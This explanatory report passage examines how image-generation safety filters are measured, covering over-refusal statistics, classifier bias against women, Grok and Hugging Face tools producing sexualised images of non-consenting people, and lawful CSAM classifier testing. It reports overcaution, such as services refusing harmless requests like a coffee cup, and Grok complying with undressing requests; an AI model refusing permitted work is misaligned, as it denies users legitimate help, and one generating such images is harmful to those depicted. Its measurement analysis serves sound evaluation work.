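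Published refusal rates differ just as widely. *AtelierEval* (2026) tests how well people and AI models write image prompts, using expert-designed tasks. Flux-Pro refused 5 of 7,200 prompts (0.07%), and a separate GPT-5.2 check flagged two more that people then judged safe. FLUX1.1 Pro's refusal rate on OVERT was several hundred times higher, at 35.9%, although the versions and settings may not match.

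*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) has a cleaner comparison because each model received all the sets of requests, though it tested chat models that read pictures, not image generators. GPT-4o mini refused 2% of neutral requests, 12% of harmless ones that seem toxic, and 4% of harmless ones on the same topics as a set of harmful requests. Attaching a blank picture raised the last two rates to 46% and 19% but left the neutral rate at 2%, so a developer who tested only neutral requests would have missed the increase.

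Removing hard cases from a harmless test set can also make a filter's false-positive rate look low. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guard (a filter for models that read pictures) blocked 76–81% of hard harmless prompts. The paper contrasts this with another study's false-positive rate of 0.0–0.4%. In that study, the guard under test had already cleared the harmless pictures, and the researchers rewrote any prompt that caused a false alarm.

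### Which pictures nudity classifiers get wrong

An average false-positive rate can also hide differences in the rate depending on who is pictured. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on about 11,000 photographs from each of two collections of pictures of people, and on 11,685 photographs without people. They treated every photograph as harmless, so any flag counted as a false positive.

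One classifier, which takes its input from a text model's image encoder, wrongly flagged one photograph without people (0.009%) and 7.5% of photographs from a web collection that included people. On the web photographs, its error rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. If the 7.5% covers the same photographs, the error rates would be roughly 19% for women and 1% for men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things like playing sport or eating.

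All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and errors were also more common for people with lighter skin and for younger people. Some of the web pictures may have been more revealing than the team assumed, which would inflate the rates. The classifiers are also old (one is the safety checker from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model), so the 17.9 points are a reason to test current filters by gender, not an estimate of their error.

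Art is even harder to classify. For *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) collected 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures. They counted all the art as harmless. The table gives the share that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
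|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector made the fewest errors on art mainly because it is more permissive in general, as its result on pornography shows. NudeNet caught nearly all the pornography here, compared with 8% of the violations in White Circle's DALL·E 3 pictures.

NudeNet, Private Detector and OpenNSFW2 agreed on only 60 of the 143 censored works, flagging 5 and passing 55. On WikiArt, NudeNet (8.3% against 5.5%) and Private Detector (7.7% against 4.5%) wrongly flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, while OpenNSFW2's rates were almost the same for both. These are 2024 results on older classifiers, and the social media platforms' own filters may behave differently.

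Newer evidence about whole systems is more limited. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini with requests to change a person's apparent identity in a picture. Requests with "gay" led to more refusals than those with "straight", and Asian and Hispanic identities led to more than Black or White ones. When requests were repeated five times, Gemini gave the same answer each time, while GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

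As with repeated attacks, repeating a refused request helps only if the outcome varies between attempts. A GPT user who tries again may therefore get the picture, but a Gemini user probably won't.

### Google's published rates for ShieldGemma 2

ShieldGemma 2 is an open-weight image filter that other developers can run. Google's report, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), gives its precision and recall on about 500 pictures per category, and the share of those pictures that broke the rules. The last column adds the false-positive rate, calculated from these three figures.

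| Category | Share in violation | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 39% | 87.6% | 89.7% | about 8% |
| Dangerous | 67% | 95.6% | 91.9% | about 9% |
| Violence | 32% | 80.3% | 90.4% | about 10% |

At the 0.5% base rate of the hypothetical service described earlier, precision for sexual content would fall from 87.6% to about 5%. That figure is too low for real traffic, because Google made the pictures by probing the limits of its policy, and ordinary pictures such as holiday photographs should cause fewer errors. The report gives no error rate for ordinary pictures.

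Google also tested ShieldGemma 2 on part of UnsafeBench, a public set of pictures, after relabelling it under its own policy. The false-positive rate was 11.3% for dangerous content and 4.1% for violence. For sexual content, Google reports no false-positive rate, only an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 64.2%. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a rival filter, reports an F1 of 76.68% for ShieldGemma 2 on 1,054 UnsafeBench pictures. It suggests that differences in threshold, instructions or test pictures might explain the gap. Google's relabelling may be the main cause, since removing many of the violation labels would usually lower precision.

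*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) used human judgments of 1,500 pictures from open generators and found that existing moderation tools had high precision but low recall. The precision is a poor guide to ordinary use because the pictures came mostly from prompts written to be harmful.

### Who decides what is harmless

Because companies' policies differ, no single set of harmless prompts suits them all. OVERT treats educational use of copyrighted characters as harmless, but Cheng and colleagues accept that some developers prefer not to generate any copyrighted content. Their method can produce a new test set for a different policy. One variant allows only works by dead authors, and another allows crime in films but not in video games. A company with the video-game rule would be right to refuse the heroin-smuggling scene that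 counted against FLUX.

A filter's false-positive rate can change a lot with the policy it is given. Google tested LlavaGuard, another open filter, on the UnsafeBench violence pictures, using the same labels for both policies. LlavaGuard flagged 87% of the pictures labeled harmless when given its own policy and 60% when given Google's. Some of the 87% may be correct flags under a stricter rule in LlavaGuard's policy.

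*Moderator* (2024) reviewed the rules of social media platforms and the law in several countries, and found that moderation needs differ by platform, region and user group. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the guidelines of five image platforms with the behaviour of five models and found mismatches, sometimes because the models censored too much.

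Testers and companies may disagree about which requests a filter should permit. Testers can partly avoid this problem by separately reporting how often the filter refuses requests that the company's published policy permits and how often it refuses requests that the tester thinks the policy should permit. The company has to explain the first rate because those refusals contradict its policy, while the second rate can be used to argue that the policy is too strict.

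Some refusals are hard to classify. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chat service refused 116 of 120 harmless picture requests in conversations that had earlier run into its content rules, including all 30 requests for a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in new conversations. A company may want extra caution after a violation, but surely not so much that the service refuses to draw a coffee cup. A benchmark that opens a new chat for each prompt would not detect these refusals.

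### Pictures that come back changed

Instead of refusing, a system can also return a different picture from the one requested, as ChatGPT did when it removed public figures' names from prompts for DALL·E 3. OVERT counts such a picture as an accepted request and a safety test counts it as a safe outcome, so neither result shows that the user didn't get the requested picture.

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword harmless prompts to make refusals less likely. For prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. If accepted prompts kept their meaning at that rate, the share of users who got what they asked for rose from 26% to about 43%, although ChatGPT accepted 97% of the reworded prompts.

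Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, call a missing or barely visible edit "soft erasure". They gave three open-weight editing models 84 portraits and 20 instructions, producing 5,040 edits, and scored each from 1 to 5, counting 2 or below as erasure. In one example, a model was told to show a person as a wheelchair user and returned the portrait unchanged. They don't attribute this to safety filters, and a weak editing model would produce the same result.

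AI judges may miss many cases where a model fails to make the requested edit. On the same 500 edits, they gave one of the three models an average success score of 3.90, while people gave it 2.97. The models also lightened skin without being asked, in 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black people and 44% of edits of White people.

*InGuard* (2026) reports benign disturbance, the share of harmless requests that a filter either blocks or alters in meaning, according to an AI judge that compares the pictures made with and without the filter. Outsiders testing a closed service can't calculate it because they can't switch the filter off. The measure also leaves out prompts that look risky but produce a safe picture, which are the ones in OVERT.

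### When many false positives are acceptable

The case for strict filters rests on unequal harm. A person who can't get a permitted picture loses some time, while a person whose face appears in a fake nude can't undo it. If *p* is the chance that a request is forbidden, blocking it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a wrongful refusal / (cost of a wrongful refusal + cost of a miss)

If allowing a forbidden request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the filter should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being forbidden. Almost all the requests it refused near that threshold would be harmless, but the policy could still be right.

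This argument assumes that the extra refusals prevent unsafe outcomes. On OVERT's sexual-content prompts, Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless ones and DALL·E 3's API refused 34%. Imagen 3 had a safe outcome on every harmful prompt and DALL·E 3 on 99.5%. With about 200 prompts of each kind, Imagen 3 had about 68 more wrongful refusals and one fewer unsafe outcome, and a difference of one could easily be chance. Even if it is real, counting one unsafe outcome as equal to 1,000 wrongful refusals would justify the extra refusals only if harmless requests of this kind outnumber harmful ones by less than about 15 to 1.

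The ratio is also much lower in other categories. ChatGPT refused 91% of OVERT's prompts about public information on organisations, such as Buckingham Palace's visiting hours, though it is hard to think of a harm that would justify refusing them.

In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT-Image-2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. When models refused harmless prompts, repeating the request sometimes worked, and in other cases the team had to add that the content was fictional. A refusal that a second attempt overcomes may be only a minor inconvenience to harmless users, but it also gives little protection, because anyone with bad intentions can ask again too.

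Wrongful refusals also fall repeatedly on the same people. An artist who paints nudes faces the 8% or 35% refusal rate every working day, whatever the average for all traffic. A developer that wants to strictly block fake nudes of real people could refuse fewer harmless requests by applying its strictest threshold only to pictures of identifiable people and a looser one to paintings and invented characters.

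## Grok and Hugging Face, where plain requests got through

A strict threshold for pictures of identifiable people helps only if a service applies it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, would undress people in photographs in response to plain requests. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against its own rules. Six months later, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, got similar results from image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open-weight models.

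Nobody needed a jailbreak in either case, so the useful measure is the plain-request failure rate, not the attack success rate. The plain-request failure rate is the share of undisguised requests for forbidden pictures that succeed. Testers have to measure it separately, because a filter that stops attacks can still miss plain requests, as one classifier in Jin and colleagues' benchmark did.

### 6,700 images an hour

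The best-known number from the Grok case comes from Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of real people). She estimated that Grok was generating about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, which would be about 160,000 over a full day. The Decoder reports her estimate in *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* but doesn't explain how she counted. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

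These counts are evidence of harm, but they can't show how well Grok's filter worked because they don't include the number of requests. Grok could have made 6,700 images an hour by granting all of 6,700 requests or by refusing 99% of 670,000. OpenAI's claimed 3 billion images a week is about 18 million an hour, so OpenAI would match Oh's figure if 0.04% of its images were of this kind.

A count can also fall while the filter stays the same. For example, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make requests. xAI also added a block, announcing on 14 January "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to all users on X, including subscribers. In countries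 where such pictures are illegal, X also blocked the creation of images of real people in underwear or similar clothing.

Grok's public account began posting far fewer of the pictures. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom called the changes a welcome development. But the announcement was about the account that posts publicly on X, and people could also use Grok as a private chatbot.

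### Reuters tries again

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK then tested whether Grok would still make sexualised images of people who had not consented. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating poses, with invented stories about friends, colleagues and strangers.

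This is a good design. Everyone pictured was a reporter taking part, so the test had no outside victims. A photograph doesn't show consent, so testers normally have to guess whether an edit was allowed. Here the prompts to Grok included a statement that the person had not agreed, so a refusal was clearly the right answer.

The rates and 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*.

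| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images returned | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53% to 80% |

Reuters could not tell whether the second rate was lower because of a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. Randomness is plausible, since a gap this large would occur by chance at least one time in ten if nothing had changed. The real uncertainty is larger because some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, and a chatbot that has agreed once may be more likely to agree again. The first batch also began on the day xAI announced its block, so a few of the 55 prompts may have reached Grok before the block took effect.

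In 31 of the 45 successes in the first batch, a reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. The Independent doesn't give the total number of prompts with that warning, but it must be between 31 and 41, because only ten prompts failed. Grok therefore complied with between 76% and 100% of them. The same reasoning gives 63% to 100% for prompts saying that the images would be used to degrade someone, 17 of which succeeded.

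Across both batches, 24 of 98 prompts produced no sexualised image of the person. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In the other 17, it gave no response, returned a generic error, or drew a different, apparently AI-generated person. A filter may have caused some of these outcomes, and a technical fault or poor edit may have caused others. Grok's deliberate refusal rate was therefore between 7% and 24%, and narrowing that range would require xAI's logs.

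Reuters ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. The Independent doesn't say how many prompts each rival received. If each received all 98, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3%. The comparison is more informative than Grok's rate alone because one group of testers sent similar requests to every system.

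A single attack success rate is not enough to describe a filter. White Circle's adaptive software got explicit nudity out of both Google's and OpenAI's image models, yet Gemini and ChatGPT refused every plain request from Reuters. Publishing only the adaptive rate would make these services look closer to Grok than they are, while publishing only the plain rate would hide the weakness White Circle found.

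Grok's 82% can't be ranked against White Circle's figures, though. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and it counted pictures in bikinis and humiliating poses, which fall outside White Circle's narrower definition of a violation. Reuters also sent no harmless requests, so its test doesn't measure how often the three rivals would refuse them. A rule against editing any real person in a bikini, for example, would also stop a swimwear shop from changing the background of a catalogue photograph.

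Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use, while Alphabet did not reply. X and xAI did not address detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two batches, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

### What regulators have done about Grok

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the UK's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision.

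Ofcom's list of issues covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it, and how X handled the reports. The list does not include how often Grok refused a forbidden request, so X could do well or badly on every issue regardless of how good its image filter is.

During the investigation, SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, also stopped UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone Grok chatbot, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. X did not immediately comment on Ofcom's October statement.

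The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on 26 January, after France had called the images "clearly illegal" and pointed to a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates online platforms. In December, the week the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle was still calling the Commission's investigation a stress test for the Digital Services Act. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such pictures, and California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit imagery.

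### Nine models and one request

xAI runs Grok, so there is one company to ask about its filters. Hugging Face mostly hosts things that other people made. In July 2026 it had over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are web pages where anybody can run a model without installing it.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, identified the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model one AI-generated picture of a person and one direct request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine models complied.

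The nine image-editing models were the top of Hugging Face's own ranking, so the result is better evidence about popular tools than about less popular ones. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of such models that comply would run from 45% to 94%. Each model had only one try, and either of the two that didn't comply might have done so on the next attempt or with a different picture.

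Seven out of nine is also easy to misread as a 78% failure rate for each tool. Some tools probably comply nearly every time, and a few almost never do. Someone who wants a fake nude can try one tool after another until one works, so the failure rate of the worst popular tool matters more to them than the average.

The team also looked at whether the Spaces had filters. It collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 types of task and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that output pictures or video. A letter from US Senator Margaret Hassan, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, puts the number of Spaces at nearly 500. Only 3% of them, or about 15, showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

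An audit of code can show whether a filter exists, which researchers assume in most tests of commercial services, but not how well the filter works. Most of the few Spaces with a check used the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, one of the old classifiers that wrongly flagged women more often than men in Leu and colleagues' study. GLM-5.2 could also have missed safeguards outside a Space's code, such as a filter on an outside service that the Space sends requests to. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that misclassification is possible but give no error rate for this step.

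### A week of requests that produced nothing

AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and recorded a week of user submissions to find out what people ask of such tools. The Spaces made no pictures and showed every user an error message. Removing duplicates left 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Google's AI model Gemma 4 sorted them by type, and people checked a subset of the results.

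Gemma classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Some coverage, including IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, describes all 83% as attempts to undress someone, but the report's category also includes requests to leave the person dressed and put them in a sexual pose.

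According to the report, 6.7% of the sexual requests were aimed at a minor, which is about 4.9% of all requests. A follow-up note from AI Forensics gives "up to 4.5%" but doesn't make clear what that is a percentage of. The difference is small, and the people who checked Gemma's labels could presumably explain it, but the report doesn't publish how often they agreed with the model.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could be too high. A user who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each attempt counts as a new submission. The team chose not to store anything that identified users, so it can't tell whether the requests came from many people or a few persistent ones. People who want a background removed also have plenty of other tools, while someone ChatGPT has just refused may go looking for a Space.

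The trap measures demand, so it gives an estimate of the base rate, which outsiders almost never get. About 61% of requests (73% × 83%) sought to sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. Some of those pictures may have shown consenting adults or invented people, but the share is still far above the 0.5% assumed earlier for the invented service. The trap can't give a failure rate, because the Spaces had no filter to test and no generated pictures to judge.

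A strict filter is easier to justify when harmful requests are this common. On the invented service, only about a third of the requests blocked by a filter with 96% recall and a 1% false-positive rate were harmful. At a base rate of 61%, about 99% would be. With the same recall, even a filter that wrongly blocked 10% of harmless requests would have stopped about 629 of the 655 sexualising requests in the trap and refused about 43 harmless ones. A host of small image-editing tools can therefore tolerate a false-positive rate that would be indefensible in ChatGPT.

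### Hugging Face's answer

Hugging Face's policy already forbids sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to Hassan's letter, which cites a report in the magazine WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt and said it was working on the problem. It also said it would not be technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August which technical limits prevented this and how many such tools it had found and removed. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

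Hugging Face had faced similar complaints a year earlier. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face's head of communications said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and invited people to report it. User reports work badly for this kind of harm because the person in the photograph usually doesn't know which tool somebody used.

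Hugging Face has a point about arbitrary code, because a Space can be almost any program and a filter has to know where that program outputs its pictures. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, respond that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use the Gradio framework, which lets other software send them requests automatically. AI Forensics built a system that sends such requests and found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. Hugging Face could run this kind of test on each Space before listing it and after every update, without scanning every user's pictures.

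Deciding what counts as a violation is harder. A nudity detector alone would flag consensual and entirely fictional pictures, so Bouchaud and Faddoul propose flagging a picture only if it is sexual and its face matches the one in the uploaded photograph. Requiring both reduces false positives but misses more violations, the opposite of the stacked filters described earlier, where either filter could block a picture. If each check catches 90% of what it should and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and their errors are unrelated, the pair catches 81% of violations and wrongly flags about 0.25% of pictures that should trigger neither check.

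Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that the face-match threshold is arbitrary, that a nudity detector misses sexualised pictures of clothed people, and that the method doesn't work for celebrities drawn without an uploaded photograph. NudeNet, one detector they suggest, missed most of the violations in White Circle's DALL·E 3 pictures, but it would probably do better on a Space with no filter, where more of the violations should be obvious. Their note shows that automatic testing is feasible but not how reliable it is, because it doesn't give the number of Spaces tested or the error rate.

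### Scoring a filter that the host can leave out

The filters on an open-weight model such as FLUX.2 dev depend on who hosts it. A developer can accurately report an ASR of 2% with the filter on, but that figure won't apply to hosts that leave the filter out.

If *s* is the share of requests that go to hosts who run the filter, then

failure rate in use = s × (rate with filter) + (1 − s) × (rate without filter)

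Suppose an open-weight model makes a forbidden picture for 80% of plain forbidden requests on its own and for 2% with its filter.

| Share of forbidden requests that meet a filter | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 3% | 77.7% |

The last row uses the 3% from AI Forensics' audit and assumes that all Spaces get equal traffic. People who want forbidden pictures will move to hosts without filters, so *s* for their requests will be lower than the share of hosts that run one. Even a perfect filter would only lower the rate in the last row from 77.7% to 77.6%.

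The developer of such a model could therefore report two rates, with and without the recommended filter, and put the one without the filter first, measured on plain requests. Leading with that rate gives credit for work that still has an effect after users download the model, such as removing explicit pictures from the training data. The developer should also state whether the filter is on by default and whether the licence requires hosts to keep it. It could sample public deployments every few months, as AI Forensics did, and publish the share that still run a filter.

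Even the figure for the model alone soon goes out of date, because other people retrain open models and share the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* describes a study of variants built mainly on the open models Flux and Stable Diffusion. Of the studied variants, 35,000 were for making deepfakes, and the hosting site Civitai has since committed to removing them. A test at release can't cover variants that don't exist yet, but a developer could test the likely ones by retraining a copy in-house on explicit pictures and reporting how much the failure rate rises.

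This would be a lot to ask of every hobbyist who uploads a variant, and it may not be necessary. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI video online comes disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few sites distribute most of their variants. Testing those base models and having those sites run checks would probably cover much of the problem.

Standards for such tests have begun to appear. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* reports that ETSI, a European standards body, has published requirements for generative AI that include test scenarios and pass/fail criteria. Passing a short test would be weak evidence of safety, as is OpenAI's result of zero failures on a few dozen extremism prompts.

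## Filters against child sexual abuse material, which few may lawfully test

AI Forensics could test Hugging Face's image-editing tools without harming anyone because the person in its test picture didn't exist. Using a fictional person would still be a crime in a test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). UK law covers any CSAM that appears to be a photograph, including computer-generated images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a similar position in the United States, where red teaming a model (attacking it to find its weaknesses) with CSAM, "even simulated", is illegal.

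### Why the usual tests fail

In a test of attack success rate for child sexual abuse material, the tester would create an illegal image with every successful attack. The tester would create none if every attack failed, but nobody can know the result in advance.

Measuring an output filter's recall is even harder, because the tester needs forbidden pictures to test it on. OpenAI generated 685 forbidden pictures to measure its filters for Images 2.0. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 illegal pictures, all caught by the filter, to show with 95% confidence that a CSAM filter has a recall of at least 99%.

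In the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains a proposed testing scheme to Parliament, the UK government accepted that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk in doing so. As a result, it said, developers could not tell when a safeguard failed or whether a repair had worked.

### What a developer can measure lawfully

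A developer can lawfully test the prompt filter by sending it written requests with the image generator disconnected. If 60 of 3,000 hostile requests pass, the bypass rate is 2%, so the ASR can't be higher than 2%. That limit applies only to those requests, and the test leaves out edits in which the words are innocent but the uploaded photograph is the problem. OpenAI's general moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that the model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

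Testers can also measure the two skills separately, using pictures of consenting adults to test nudity detection and pictures of clothed people whose ages are known to test age estimation. Suppose the filter recognises 95% of the nude pictures and 90% of the children. Its estimated recall is 95% on a service that forbids all nudity, because only the nudity check is needed. On a service that allows adult nudity, both checks must work, so the estimate falls to 85.5% if their errors are unrelated.

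Both estimates assume that the checks work equally well on pictures nobody has tested them on, which is a big assumption given how much NudeNet's recall varied between services. Still, a service that bans nudity has a safeguard it can test much more directly, and this is a point in favour of the ban.

Services detect known images with perceptual hash matching. Software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of confirmed CSAM. The match can survive resizing and compression. Suppliers of such lists include the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of online child abuse in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. A tester could measure how reliable the matching is without illegal material by putting harmless photographs on a test list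 and checking whether the software recognises altered copies.

Hash matching recognises only known images, so it is more useful for checking uploads and training data than for checking a generator's output, which is normally new. To detect new images, services need a classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five were commercially available, and that most platforms that disclosed using an outside supplier's classifier named Google's or the one from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. The article argues that suppliers with so few competitors, working with data that is illegal to possess, have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses.

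### OpenAI's classifier for new images

OpenAI announced its own classifier on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). NCMEC helped develop it. The classifier gives each image a risk score, which reviewers use to decide what to look at first, and separately indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI lists a model card for the classifier on its deployment safety page.

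OpenAI found in early internal tests that the classifier would cut the number of images needing review by 48% while catching about the same number of abusive ones, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92.

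OpenAI also said that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as new CSAM in tests on images from live use, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If the 72% and the 48% describe the same images, the old system's precision was about 37%.

| For every 100 images that the old system flagged | Old system | New classifier |
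|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 100 | 52 |
| Confirmed as abusive | 37 | 37 |
| Not confirmed | 63 | 15 |

On these figures, false flags fell by about three quarters. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* gives the 48% as the drop in false flags alone. This doesn't fit the other two figures, because precision would then have risen only from 57% to 72% instead of doubling.

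These figures include neither a recall nor a false-positive rate. If the new system finds "about the same number" of abusive images as the old one, it also misses about the same number, which could be 5% of them or half. The 72% would also be lower on a service where abusive images are rarer.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to vetted organisations and requires people to review its results. John Buckley, OpenAI's head of child safety public policy, said that individual developers without specialised training would not get it. This restriction seems right, because an offender with access could check pictures with the classifier before sharing them. But it means that few outsiders can verify OpenAI's figures.

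A hotline that already handles child sexual abuse images lawfully could measure a classifier's recall by running it on each newly confirmed image, before adding the image to a hash list, and calculating the share it flags. The hotline would have to exclude images it received because the same classifier had flagged them, or the measured recall would be too high.

### The UK's authorised testers

Sections 111 and 112 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The defence can cover tests of whether a technology could create prohibited material, and investigations of whether somebody built or adapted it for that purpose. The offences include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. The scheme could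 therefore cover tests of the undressing tools on Hugging Face. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of tools for generating CSAM.

The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the Home Office's memorandum adds government officials. These testers could test a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. The government promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament must approve the regulations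 but does not vote on who is authorised.

The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only if regulations have been made and the tester is authorised under them. A related offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSA image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years, was not yet in force in late August. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to make CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. But examining one of those models requires possessing it, so testers will need the defence more once the offence takes effect.

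The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the government's factsheet describes as a 26,385% increase. That implies only 13 the year before. Like the counts of Grok's pictures, these figures don't show any model's failure rate, which authorised testers could measure but hotlines can't.

Even authorised testers will presumably want to make as few illegal pictures as possible. They could stop as soon as the filter lets one through, but their estimate of its failure rate would then be very imprecise. If this happened on attempt 400, the best estimate would be 0.25%, with a 95% interval from about 0.006% to 0.9%. That is enough to show that a filter can fail, but not to compare two good filters.

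The testing scheme is also voluntary. Sections 111 and 112 permit testing but don't require developers to submit models or testers to publish results. A separate power in the same Act lets ministers extend duties in the Online Safety Act to AI services, including the duty to report child sexual abuse content. By 31 December 2026, the government must report to Parliament on its progress towards using that power, unless it lays draft regulations first.

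OpenAI wants similar legal protection in the United States and supports New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, a bill that it says would clearly protect companies' responsible work to detect, classify and report such material. A British authorisation wouldn't remove the American prohibition that OpenAI describes, so a company with staff or servers in both countries would have to keep the whole test in the UK or get protection in both.

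### When a flag can become a police report

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it reports any user who tries to generate or upload CSAM to NCMEC and bans the account. Human experts review content only after a classifier flags it. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a flag, the company reports an innocent person as a suspected child abuser.

The base-rate problem is especially severe here because abusive images are a tiny share of what a general service handles. In a hypothetical example, a service checks 1 billion images a week, 1,000 of them abusive, and its classifier catches 900 of those. The last column assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm one in 200 of the harmless images they see.

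| FPR | Harmless images flagged each week | Precision before review | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 0.009% | 50,000 |
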